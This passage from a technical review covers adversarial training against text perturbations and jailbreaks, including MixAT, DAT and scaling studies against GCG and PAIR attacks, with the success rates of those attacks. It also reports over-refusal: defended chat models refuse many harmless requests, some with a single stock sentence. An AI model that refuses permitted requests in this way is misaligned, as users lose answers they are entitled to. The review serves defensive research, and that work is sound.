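The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes two later methods that use synonyms. SAFER averages a model's predictions over random synonym substitutions. DNE trains on the hardest blend it can find of each word's embedding and its synonyms' embeddings. DNE had a smaller drop under attack than SAFER on four of six datasets, with the largest difference, 16 points, on MRPC, but it had a larger drop on the other two. It also had lower clean accuracy on all six. Training on the hardest blend therefore gave no consistent advantage.

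PGD, whose embedding shifts aren't limited to synonyms, did better than SAFER on all six datasets. On SST-2, the drop was 73.9% for PGD and 80.3% for SAFER. But when Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, SAFER did better in all four pairings. For a model trained on customer reviews and tested on film reviews, the drop was 74.3% for SAFER and 81.2% for PGD. PGD's worst-case training may fit a model's weaknesses on one dataset too closely, but SAFER also randomises its predictions at test time, which could explain its advantage just as well.

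### Variants that a language model writes

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, give a mathematical reason to prefer chosen perturbations. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, a small shift $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \langle g, \delta\rangle.$$

The loss changes most when $\delta$ points along the gradient $g$. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $g$, so a shift along it hardly changes the loss. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a shift along $g$ changes the loss about 28 times as much as a typical random shift of the same length.

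This argument is much weaker for real edits. A typo often moves the embeddings too far for the approximation to hold, and a developer chooses among a limited number of typos instead of all possible directions. The effect of picking the worst of five misspelt sentences therefore depends on how much their losses vary.

Cohen and colleagues tested a method called SDBN-p. Before training, GPT-5.2 writes 5 or 10 variants of each example that keep the meaning but are meant to raise the loss. One variant changes "campus" to "camtpus" and "year was" to "yea waIs". During training, the method calculates the model's loss on every variant and trains on the one with the highest loss.

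They compared SDBN-p with EDA, an older method that randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words. They used question-answering tasks rather than classification, with only 200 training examples. SQuAD scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and TweetQA scores are F1.

| Model and task | Test input | No augmentation | Random edits (EDA) | Highest-loss variant (SDBN-p) |
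|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SQuAD | Clean | 58.9 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| | Swapped words | 32.4 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuAD | Clean | 58.0 | 59.5 | 72.8 |
| | Keyboard typos | 47.4 | 50.1 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, TweetQA | Clean | 68.1 | 70.0 | 80.8 |
| | Deleted characters | 51.6 | 53.1 | 65.6 |

SDBN-p won every comparison, and for Qwen it also cut relative degradation from 18% without augmentation to 5%. But the results don't show that picking the highest-loss variant caused these gains. EDA made one lightly edited copy of each example and used it half the time, while SDBN-p always trained on a variant and had several to choose from. Like many of the test inputs, GPT-5.2's variants also contain character errors, which EDA's edits don't. A fairer test would be to pick at random from the same GPT-5.2 variants, but Cohen and colleagues didn't run one.

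A related method, SDBN-h, was tested on classifiers. It edits single characters by picking a type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, trying it at every position in the sentence, and using the gradient to choose the most damaging position, much as HotFlip does. DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, was trained on 1,000 clean examples to classify how two words are related. When the test inputs had a deleted character, accuracy was 60.7% with ordinary training and 65.1% with SDBN-h. Random noise in the embeddings gave 61.2%, and worst-case shifts of the embeddings gave 60.8%. For this kind of error, using realistic edits made more difference than whether the embedding noise was random or optimised. The comparison didn't include random character edits, so the effect of choosing the worst position is again unknown.

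In other experiments, worst-case embedding shifts helped most when data was scarce. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, they raised BERT's clean accuracy from 36.3% to 43.3% with 5% of the training data, but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with all of it. In one small-data experiment with DeBERTa, the gain with LoRA was 23.6 points on clean questions and 17 to 19 points on altered ones, while the gain with full fine-tuning was about 1 point on both. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial signal is more effective with LoRA because LoRA adjusts few weights. But the LoRA gain was larger on clean questions than on altered ones, so the method was mainly improving the classifier in general, perhaps because the ordinary LoRA models had not finished learning the task.

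### Larger classifiers

Howe and colleagues studied whether simply using a bigger model would be enough. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion, on tasks such as detecting spam and classifying film reviews.

Increasing model size alone didn't reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no visible difference.

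Larger models learned more from each adversarial example. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Large and small models benefited about equally, so a large model that started out more robust kept about the same lead.

Training on random examples protected models less than training on optimised ones. When Howe and colleagues trained small models on texts with random tokens at the end, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that crude defences can bring a success rate down from nearly 100%, while a model that already resists half the attacks needs something more sophisticated. Training on GCG examples, by contrast, protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token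 at a time.

Protection also depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. After training on attacks at the end of a text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. A developer who expects attacks in several places would therefore have to train on attacks in those places, even with a model that has billions of parameters.

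On the spam task, Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the developer uses more compute for adversarial training. If attack compute grows as defence compute to the power 0.5, doubling the defence compute means the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much as before. The measured exponent was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker had the advantage. Attacking larger models took more compute relative to defending them, and if that trend continued, defenders would eventually have the advantage. This is an extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters and one attack method. The exponent was even lower when the training hadn't included the attack being used.

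## Training chat models to refuse harmful requests however they are worded

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a request will sometimes answer the same request when it is worded differently. The model should refuse every version, so rewording is another input perturbation it has to withstand.

Two recent defences combine varied wordings with optimisation. MixAT starts from reworded requests, and Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) starts from requests sampled from a diffusion language model. Both then search for the change to the model's internal representation of a request that makes a harmful answer most likely. In their developers' tests, the resulting models resisted attacks much better than models trained with only the varied wordings or only the optimisation, but they also refused many more harmless requests.

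### How MixAT trains a model

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) builds on continuous adversarial training (CAT), which shifts the embeddings of a request much as PGD does for scoring models. CAT always starts its search from the original request, while MixAT starts about half of its searches from a paraphrase.

1. The program takes a batch of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that."
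2. With probability 0.5, it replaces the requests with paraphrases, which another language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies.
3. Over ten steps, it searches for the small shift in the embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely.
4. It updates the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. Ordinary chats in the training data discourage the model from refusing everything.

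Let $x'$ be the request after step 2, $\delta$ the shift, $\hat{y}$ the harmful answer and $y_s$ the refusal. The loss on a harmful request is

$$\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x'+\delta) - \log P_\theta(y_s \mid x'+\delta).$$

The search in step 3 raises the first term, and the weight update lowers the whole expression.

Dékány and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They made each request directly and with six kinds of attack, and counted how many requests got a harmful answer at least once ("any attack" in the table). They also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that can look harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B in per cent.

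| Training | Paraphrases | Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | Optimised added text (GCG) | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Shifts only (CAT) | 47.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Shifts added to paraphrases (MixAT) | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

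Training only on paraphrases left the model vulnerable to GCG, and training only on shifts left it vulnerable to paraphrases. In both cases, some attack succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests.

Most of the improvement came from using both paraphrases and shifts, but starting the shifts from the paraphrases also helped. The last two rows differ by only three requests out of 40. However, Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison at nine settings, with paraphrases in 10% to 90% of the batches. The any-attack rate averaged 14% for MixAT and 38% for separate batches, and MixAT did better in eight of the nine settings.

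Training also worked better when the attacks were updated as the model changed. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all of them in advance against the untrained model, the any-attack rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B.

MixAT also worked on larger models. Its any-attack rate was 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 92.5% and 82.5% for CAT. It did much worse on Mistral-7B, where the rate was 52.5%. Including GCG attacks in a tenth of the training halved Zephyr's any-attack rate to 7.5%, but raised the cost of a training run from about $11 to $80.

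### How much the results vary

The test set has only 40 requests, so each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Many of the attacks also involve chance, so Dékány and colleagues attacked the same trained models three times. The CAT model's any-attack rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR alone succeeded on 42.5% of requests in one run and 5% in another. MixAT's any-attack rate varied much less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

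Dékány and colleagues then trained Zephyr with MixAT three times from different random seeds. The any-attack rate was 12.5% each time, but the models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests. They don't know why the share of harmless requests answered varies so much.

MixAT was clearly more robust than CAT, since its worst run was far better than CAT's best. It was also more robust on 240 requests without GCG, where the rates were 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT. But the 10-point difference in the share of harmless requests answered could easily be due to chance.

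The study's most promising result may be the one where every search started from a paraphrase, instead of only half of them. The any-attack rate was 12.5% and the model still answered 93.6% of harmless requests, though it gave harmful answers to 7.5% of direct requests, compared with none at the default setting. That is a much better balance than the default's, but it comes from one training run.

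### DAT's coverage argument

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an adversarially trained model may refuse an elaborate optimised attack but answer the same request after a simple change of tense or language. They argue that this happens because its training covered too few of the ways people might word a request.

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss around the requests in its training set. What matters in use is the same average over the whole distribution $q$ of harmful requests and answers:

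$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \ell(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

A better search for $\delta$ finds harder cases near the known requests, but it may never reach a wording far from all of them. DAT therefore adds starting points to the search.

DAT gets its requests from a diffusion language model. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they are suited to producing an answer from a request. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also start from an answer and produce requests that might have led to it. DAT has four steps.

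1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, the diffusion model LLaDA generates 1,000 requests that fit a harmful answer.
2. The chat model answers them before any training, and an automatic judge scores the answers. DAT keeps the 16 most effective requests per behaviour, 1,600 in total.
3. During training, DAT searches for the worst shift in each request's embeddings, as CAT does, over 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.
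4. It updates the weights to favour a refusal over the harmful answer. A penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on ordinary chats close to those of the original model.

Hu and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's requests, and suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

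where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the diffusion model's distribution of requests and the real one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$ anyway, so the theorem is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't measure it. The theorem also concerns everything the diffusion model might produce, while DAT trains on a small selection of its most effective requests. The case for DAT therefore rests on the experiments.

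### Does wider coverage work?

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. The "any attack" column also includes repeated direct requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion wordings | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
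| Shifts only (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion wordings only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |

Removing either the wordings or the optimisation raised the any-attack rate from 36% to 88%. The CAT and DAT runs also differed in learning rate and batch size, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT with GCG and 93% for CAT.

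Nearly all of DAT's advantage over CAT and MixAT comes from the diffusion wordings. The same diffusion model produced these wordings for both training and testing, though for different requests. The test allowed 1,024 attempts per request. Against everything else in the Llama test, MixAT failed on at most 10 requests and DAT on at least 8, so DAT had no clear advantage. Still, the other defences are weak against diffusion wordings, and Hu and colleagues found that these wordings also transfer between models much better than GCG attacks or random edits do.

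An outside test found DAT less robust than the original results suggest. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports any-attack rates for the published DAT models of 47% for Llama and 44% for Qwen, compared with 36% and 18% in the original test. The main reason was a more effective version of PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama and 35% to Qwen, up from 8% and 0%. This version was also more effective against the undefended models, succeeding on 70% and 92% of requests, so DAT still gave substantial protection.

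Diffusion wordings succeeded on only 15% and 11% of requests in the new test. DAT therefore also works against new requests in the diffusion model's style, but it works less well against requests reworded by an attacker model, although both are natural-language rewordings.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested translation, one of the simple changes on which the coverage argument is based. On Qwen2.5-7B, DAT reduced the average harmfulness score for translated requests from 15.8 to 6.0 out of 100. But three other forms of adversarial training, none of which used diffusion wordings, reduced it to between 5.6 and 6.4. The methods also differed little on Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. DAT hardly helped with requests disguised as code, reducing the score on Qwen only from 23.3 to 19.4. Too little coverage may still explain these failures, but sampling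 from one diffusion model doesn't cover every kind of change.

### Starting points or dilution?

Training on more wordings per behaviour made DAT better. When Hu and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion wordings against Llama fell from 54% to 22%, and the share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%. If Shi and colleagues' claim that too much variety spoils prompt search also applied to DAT, the extra wordings should have made it worse.

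The optimisation may be why variety didn't make the training less effective. With plain augmentation, an easy paraphrase takes up a training example but teaches the model little. DAT and MixAT first search near each wording for a shift that makes a harmful answer likely, so even a wording the model already handles may lead to a useful example.

The wordings used as starting points still have to be effective. Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 sampled wordings with training on the 16 least effective. The first model withstood diffusion wordings on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective wording gave 46%, so 16 ineffective wordings were no better than one effective one. This is a kind of dilution caused by ineffective examples rather than by variety.

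Chen and colleagues instead built variety into the search. Their method looks for 512 directions in which to shift an early layer of the model, and scores them by how strongly and how differently they change a later layer. The score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, of the matrix $C$ whose columns are those later changes. Two changes of length 3 score 4.24 if they are identical and 6 if they are perpendicular, so finding a second kind of failure raises the score more than finding the same kind again.

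Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions gave about the same robustness as training on all 512, and both did better than training on a single direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than the number of directions. But they didn't test 64 similar directions or 64 random ones, so any 64 might have worked as well.

Once a model trains on hard cases near varied wordings, giving the hardest ones extra weight seems to add little. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, did this with a method called WARDEN, which replaces the average loss with

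$$\lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how unequal the weights can be, $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ adapts during training. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 2, an example with a loss of 3 gets 73% of the weight and one with a loss of 1 gets 27%.

Adding WARDEN to MixAT cut the average success rate over four types of attack from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama 3 8B. With 40 requests per type, successes fell from two to none on Zephyr and from five to two on Llama 3 8B. WARDEN helped more when the original training was weaker, as on Mistral-7B, where adding it to CAT cut the average from 10% to 5.6%.

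### The cost in refusals and useful answers

This robustness makes the model considerably less useful to ordinary users. The table shows scores on three tests before and after MixAT training. MT-Bench measures the quality of open-ended answers, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 98.8 / 74.0 | 61.4 / 54.3 | 56.2 / 55.8 |
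| Llama 3 8B | 98.0 / 40.0 | 73.3 / 55.6 | 60.8 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2 / 40.4 | 85.3 / 62.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8 / 47.2 | 85.4 / 70.3 | 81.1 / 80.7 |

A developer who checked only MMLU would miss nearly all of the damage. Three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, though that test is designed to provoke such mistakes and the models would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests.

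The extra refusals come mainly from training on the optimised shifts. Models trained only on paraphrases still answered 72% to 94% of the harmless requests, while CAT models answered about half. Adding paraphrases to the shifts raised the share of harmless requests answered for some models and lowered it for others.

The loss on MT-Bench probably has another cause, because training on paraphrases alone lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score almost as much, to 71.6. All these models also trained on the same set of ordinary chats, and copying the answers in those chats may have made a strong model's answers worse. DAT's penalty avoids this by keeping the model close to its original outputs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge preferred DAT's answers to the original model's between 47% and 48% of the time, close to an even split.

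DAT still makes models refuse many harmless requests. Hu and colleagues report that it lowered the share answered from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. The same undefended Llama model answered 98.0% in the MixAT study, so the two studies evidently counted refusals differently, and their figures aren't comparable.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the DAT version of Qwen refused 19 of 25 harmless requests for definitions and 14 of 25 harmless questions about historical events, while the original model refused none of these. The DAT version also refused 7 of 25 harmless requests with figurative language, compared with 1 for the original.

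Its refusals were also nearly all the same. Of the 250 harmless requests, 112 got exactly "Sorry, I can't do that." When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests, a single answer made up 99.7% of them. Other ways of refusing had become less likely than before training. The model seems to have learned to answer anything that looks harmful with one stock sentence. If its answer had started as though it would comply, it rarely went on to refuse properly and mostly produced broken text.

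Their own method trains the model to respond under attack as it would to the plain request. Its any-attack rates were lower than DAT's, at 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama, but the Qwen version answered only 31% of harmless requests. In a shorter experiment on Llama, removing the ordinary chats from training cut the share of harmless requests answered from 76% to zero.

Developers can adjust this balance by changing the weight of DAT's penalty and the number of search steps, as Hu and colleagues did. At settings where the DAT-trained model answered almost as many harmless requests as the original Llama model, most attacks using diffusion wordings still succeeded, about as many as against earlier defences.

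## Why more diversity helps in some experiments and hurts in others

In most of the experiments so far, training on a wide mix of changes worked at least as well as training on a narrow one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the main claim to the contrary in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, where they call excessive diversity the likely reason augmentation lowered some of their scores.

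The table sets the main comparisons side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Tuned part | Comparison | Clean performance | Perturbed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (Shi and colleagues) | Prompt | Pooled perturbations against a hand-written prompt | – | Summaries 3 points lower, simplification 8 higher, classification about level |
| Code (Liu and colleagues) | Weights | Three levels of perturbation against one | 20.2%, against 17.1–20.7% | 17.7%, against 14.5–17.5% |
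| Instruction tuning (Alajrami and colleagues) | Weights | Perturbed share from 0% to 100%, always six kinds | Little change | Mostly within 1 point; one model gained 4.2 on one test |
| Task wordings (Sadrieh) | Weights | About six templates against one | No clean version exists | Average 2.8–6.0 points higher, worst template 7.3–10.1 higher |
| Scoring models (Tamber and colleagues) | Weights | Four kinds of training against one, each at medium strength | Little change | Similar or better against edits; as good as the specialist against inserted sentences |
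| Classifiers (Gupta and colleagues) | Weights | Five kinds of change against one, 500 examples in all | 70.4%, against 55.8–75.3% | 67.6%, against 60.3–65.3% |
| Classifiers (the PURE study) | Weights | One to four adversarial copies | – | Better at first, then flat |
| Chat models (DAT) | Weights | 16 wordings per harmful behaviour against one | Harmless requests answered: about 40% in both | Attack success 22%, against 54% |

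Only the code and table-reading experiments (Liu and Gupta) varied the number of perturbation types while keeping the training set size and the share of perturbed examples fixed. In both, the mixture beat every narrower set on the combined test, though for code it beat training on sentence perturbations alone by only 0.2 points.

Some losses still need explaining. Gupta's larger mixture trailed the single-kind models on three of the five kinds. The augmented summary prompts did worse than a hand-written one, and perturbed task descriptions lowered the code models' clean accuracy by about a point. At least five mechanisms could cause losses like these, and they need different remedies.

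### Some changes alter the right answer

Deleting a "not" is the standard example of an edit that reverses a label. Suppose a training set contains "The film is good" 30 times, labelled positive, and "The film is not good" 40 times, labelled negative. An augmentation program copies each negative review, deletes one of its five words at random and keeps the label. On average, eight of the copies will read "The film is good" but be labelled negative. The model then sees that sentence 38 times, labelled positive in 79% of cases. It will probably still learn the right answer, but with less confidence.

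Now suppose the program always deletes "not", perhaps because it treats short, common words as unimportant. All 40 copies read "The film is good", but only 43% of the labels on that sentence are positive, so a model that fits this data well will get the sentence wrong.

Adding more kinds of perturbation raises the share of wrong labels only if the new kinds change the correct answer more often, on average, than the existing ones do. If typos never change it and deletions change it in 20% of copies, an equal mix of the two has 10% wrong labels. Adding an equal share of a third kind that never changes the answer lowers this to 6.7%.

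Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, tested 12 text augmentations one at a time on GPT-2 and BERT. When they added the altered copies to the full original training data, every augmentation lowered the average F1 score on clean text, mostly by about a point or less. They suggest that scores fell partly because of wrong labels and partly because the models had already learned in pretraining what they could have learned from the copies.

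Substitution by BERT, which fills a gap with a word that suits the context, was the worst of the 12 methods for both models. It seems especially likely to reverse a label, because both "superb" and "terrible" suit the context in "The acting was great". Its poor result fits the explanation, although Okimura and colleagues didn't count how many labels each method broke.

The prompt-search results contain a similar hint. When inputs were reworded, the augmented prompts did worst relative to the manual prompt on SST-5, where synonyms can easily change the label. But the gap was 3.5 points on one small test set, so it could also be due to chance.

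### The same budget spread over more kinds

Liu and colleagues applied one perturbation to each of 30,087 instructions. A set with a single kind of perturbation has 30,087 examples of it. If the kinds are equally common, a set with three kinds has 10,029 examples of each, and a set with nine has 3,343. Perturbing only 60% of the instructions in the nine-kind set would leave about 2,006 examples of each.

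How much this matters depends on how far the lessons carry over from one kind to another. As a rough model, suppose that an example of one kind is worth $t$ examples of any other kind. With $N$ examples and $K$ kinds, the effective number for each kind is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{K}\big[1 + t(K-1)\big].$$

For nine kinds, this gives 3,343 when nothing carries over ($t=0$), 16,715 when $t$ is 0.5, and the full 30,087 when $t$ is 1.

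In the code experiment, training on other perturbations seems to have helped a lot with character errors, since the mixture matched the character specialist on them with only about a third as many character examples. Gupta's experiment partly supports the budget explanation. Giving the mixture more examples of each kind raised its average, but the specialists still did better, even though they had no more examples of their own kind than the larger mixture had.

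Perturbed examples can also take the place of clean ones in training. In *Text Augmentation in a Multi-Task View*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) measured this with four simple edits: replacing words with synonyms, dropping words, inserting synonyms and swapping words. They trained a simple classifier on BERT's features, using the same number of updates for every version.

| Edit | Best gain, altered copies only | Best gain, half the weight on originals |
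|---|---|---|
| Synonyms replaced | 1.3 (5% of words) | 2.1 (30%) |
| Words dropped | 1.8 (10%) | 2.5 (40%) |
| Synonyms inserted | 0.7 (5%) | 2.2 (50%) |
| Words swapped | 1.4 (5%) | 2.5 (40%) |

The gains are in points of clean accuracy, and the brackets show the strength that worked best. Strong edits hurt the classifier when it trained only on altered copies, but helped when the originals kept between 30% and 70% of the weight. The problem was the missing clean text, though a developer who saw only the first set of results might blame heavy perturbation. The 30% to 70% range is close to the perturbed share of 50% to 70% that Liu and colleagues recommend for code.

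### Robustness to one kind can conflict with robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can withstand two kinds of perturbation at once. Their example has two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1).$$

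The second expression means that each weak feature is mostly noise, with an average of $\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other.

With $p_0 = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is right 95% of the time. If it instead uses the sign of the sum of the weak features, it is right 99.9% of the time, because that sum averages 300 in one class and −300 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100.

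One attacker can move every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. Another can change the features by a total of 2, just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

| Classifier | No attack | Small change to every feature | One large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

By the theorem, no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. This is because the attacks can give positive and negative inputs the same feature statistics. The first attack lowers the average of a positive input's weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 and can leave its strong feature at +1 in 95% of cases. The second attack flips a negative input's strong feature, which is then also +1 in 95% of cases, and leaves its weak features at an average of −0.03.

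The two kinds of attacked input now have the same distribution. Any answer that is correct for one kind is wrong for the other, so a classifier's error rates on the two kinds add up to 100%. The same is true with the classes reversed. The average error over both attacks is therefore at least 50%.

This proof depends on attacks that destroy the evidence for the right answer, so that even a person who saw only the attacked input couldn't recover the class. If people can still understand a review after a typo and after a paraphrase, some rule handles both changes, and the impossibility result doesn't apply. That rule could still be hard for a particular model to learn from limited data.

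Tramèr and Boneh found conflicts in practice with images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Models trained on several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained and tested on a single kind. With three kinds of noise on the digits, accuracy was only about 50%. Part of that failure also came from training that made the model's gradients less useful to the attacks it was trained on, so the model looked more robust than it was.

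They also showed that an attacker can sometimes do more damage by combining weaker versions of the perturbations, such as a small rotation with a little noise. For text, this suggests testing typos and paraphrases together as well as separately.

After training on inserted text, the reranker became slightly easier to fool with word swaps, which is the closest the language-model experiments come to this conflict. The reward model became harder to fool, so the two skills don't always conflict.

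The prompt-search data show no sign of a conflict between defending against noise and defending against rewording. Shi and colleagues tested summarisation prompts tuned against noise on reworded inputs, and prompts tuned against rewording on noisy inputs. The swapped prompts scored within 0.7 ROUGE-1 points of the matched ones, and one scored slightly higher. These prompts came from PGO, not the augmentation baseline, but if noise and rewording needed very different instructions, swapping the prompts should have lowered the scores more.

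### Correct copies can mislead a model that has little data

Augmentation can raise the error on clean inputs even when every label is correct and a perfect rule exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this with linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The version below uses invented numbers and adjusts their extra data point so that it keeps the original answer.

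The true rule is $y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + 1x_3$, so its weights are (2, 0, 1). The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many rules fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1).

Next, add a perturbed copy, (1, 1, −1). Its correct answer is $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, the same as before. To fit both examples, the first two weights have to add up to 2. The smallest weights that fit both are (1, 1, 1). The learner therefore gives the first two features equal weight, although their correct weights are 2 and 0.

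Whether this helps depends on the clean test inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of feature $i$, the clean error is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-2)^2+\lambda_2(\hat\theta_2-0)^2+\lambda_3(\hat\theta_3-1)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the learned weight.

| Training data | Learned weights | Clean error if $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ | Clean error if $\lambda_1=1$, $\lambda_2=10$ |
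|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Original and one copy | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 11 |
| Original and two copies | (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The copy halves the error if the two features are equally large in ordinary inputs. If the second feature is much larger, the wrong credit costs more than the right credit saves. In their general version, where the true weights are $\theta_1^*$ and $\theta_2^*$ (with a positive sum), augmentation raises the clean error exactly when

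$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*).$$

With the weights used here, that means $\lambda_2$ must be more than three times $\lambda_1$.

The last row of the table adds a second, different copy, (1, 0, −1), whose answer is also 1. This copy fixes the first weight at 2, which removes the error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that augmentation can't raise the clean error in this setting once the examples together cover every direction in the input space. The harm here comes from having too few different copies, so more copies of the same kind wouldn't help.

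The effect should also fade as the training set grows, and it did in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. They then had an ordinary model label 500,000 more images and included these in the adversarial training, which raised clean accuracy to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Rotating and shifting the images didn't lower clean accuracy even without the extra images. It was 94.6% with standard training, 95.1% with random rotations and shifts, and 95.0% when training used the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each image.

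The text experiments don't clearly show this pattern. In Okimura and colleagues' study, nine of the 12 augmentations helped BERT when it had a tenth of the data and trained on the originals and augmented copies together, but none helped with the full dataset. The regression example would suggest the reverse. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a lot of text, which may cover the directions missing from the fine-tuning data.

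### Training signals can interfere

Two changes to the same example can also interfere with each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, when they trained a model with 150 million parameters for many passes over the same 75 million tokens.

The augmentation took three forms. The first replaced some input tokens with random ones. The second reversed half of the sequences, so that the model predicted them from right to left. The third sometimes had the model predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. Only the first resembles a perturbation in the sense used here, because the other two change the task.

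The table shows the lowest loss on unaltered text that the model had not seen. Lower is better.

| Augmentation | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.015 |
| Random tokens, 5% | 3.912 |
| Random tokens, 15% | 3.841 |
| Reversed sequences | 3.910 |
| Distant targets | 3.870 |
| Reversed sequences and distant targets | 3.841 |
| Random tokens (15%) and distant targets | 3.995 |
| All three, with 15% random tokens | 3.879 |
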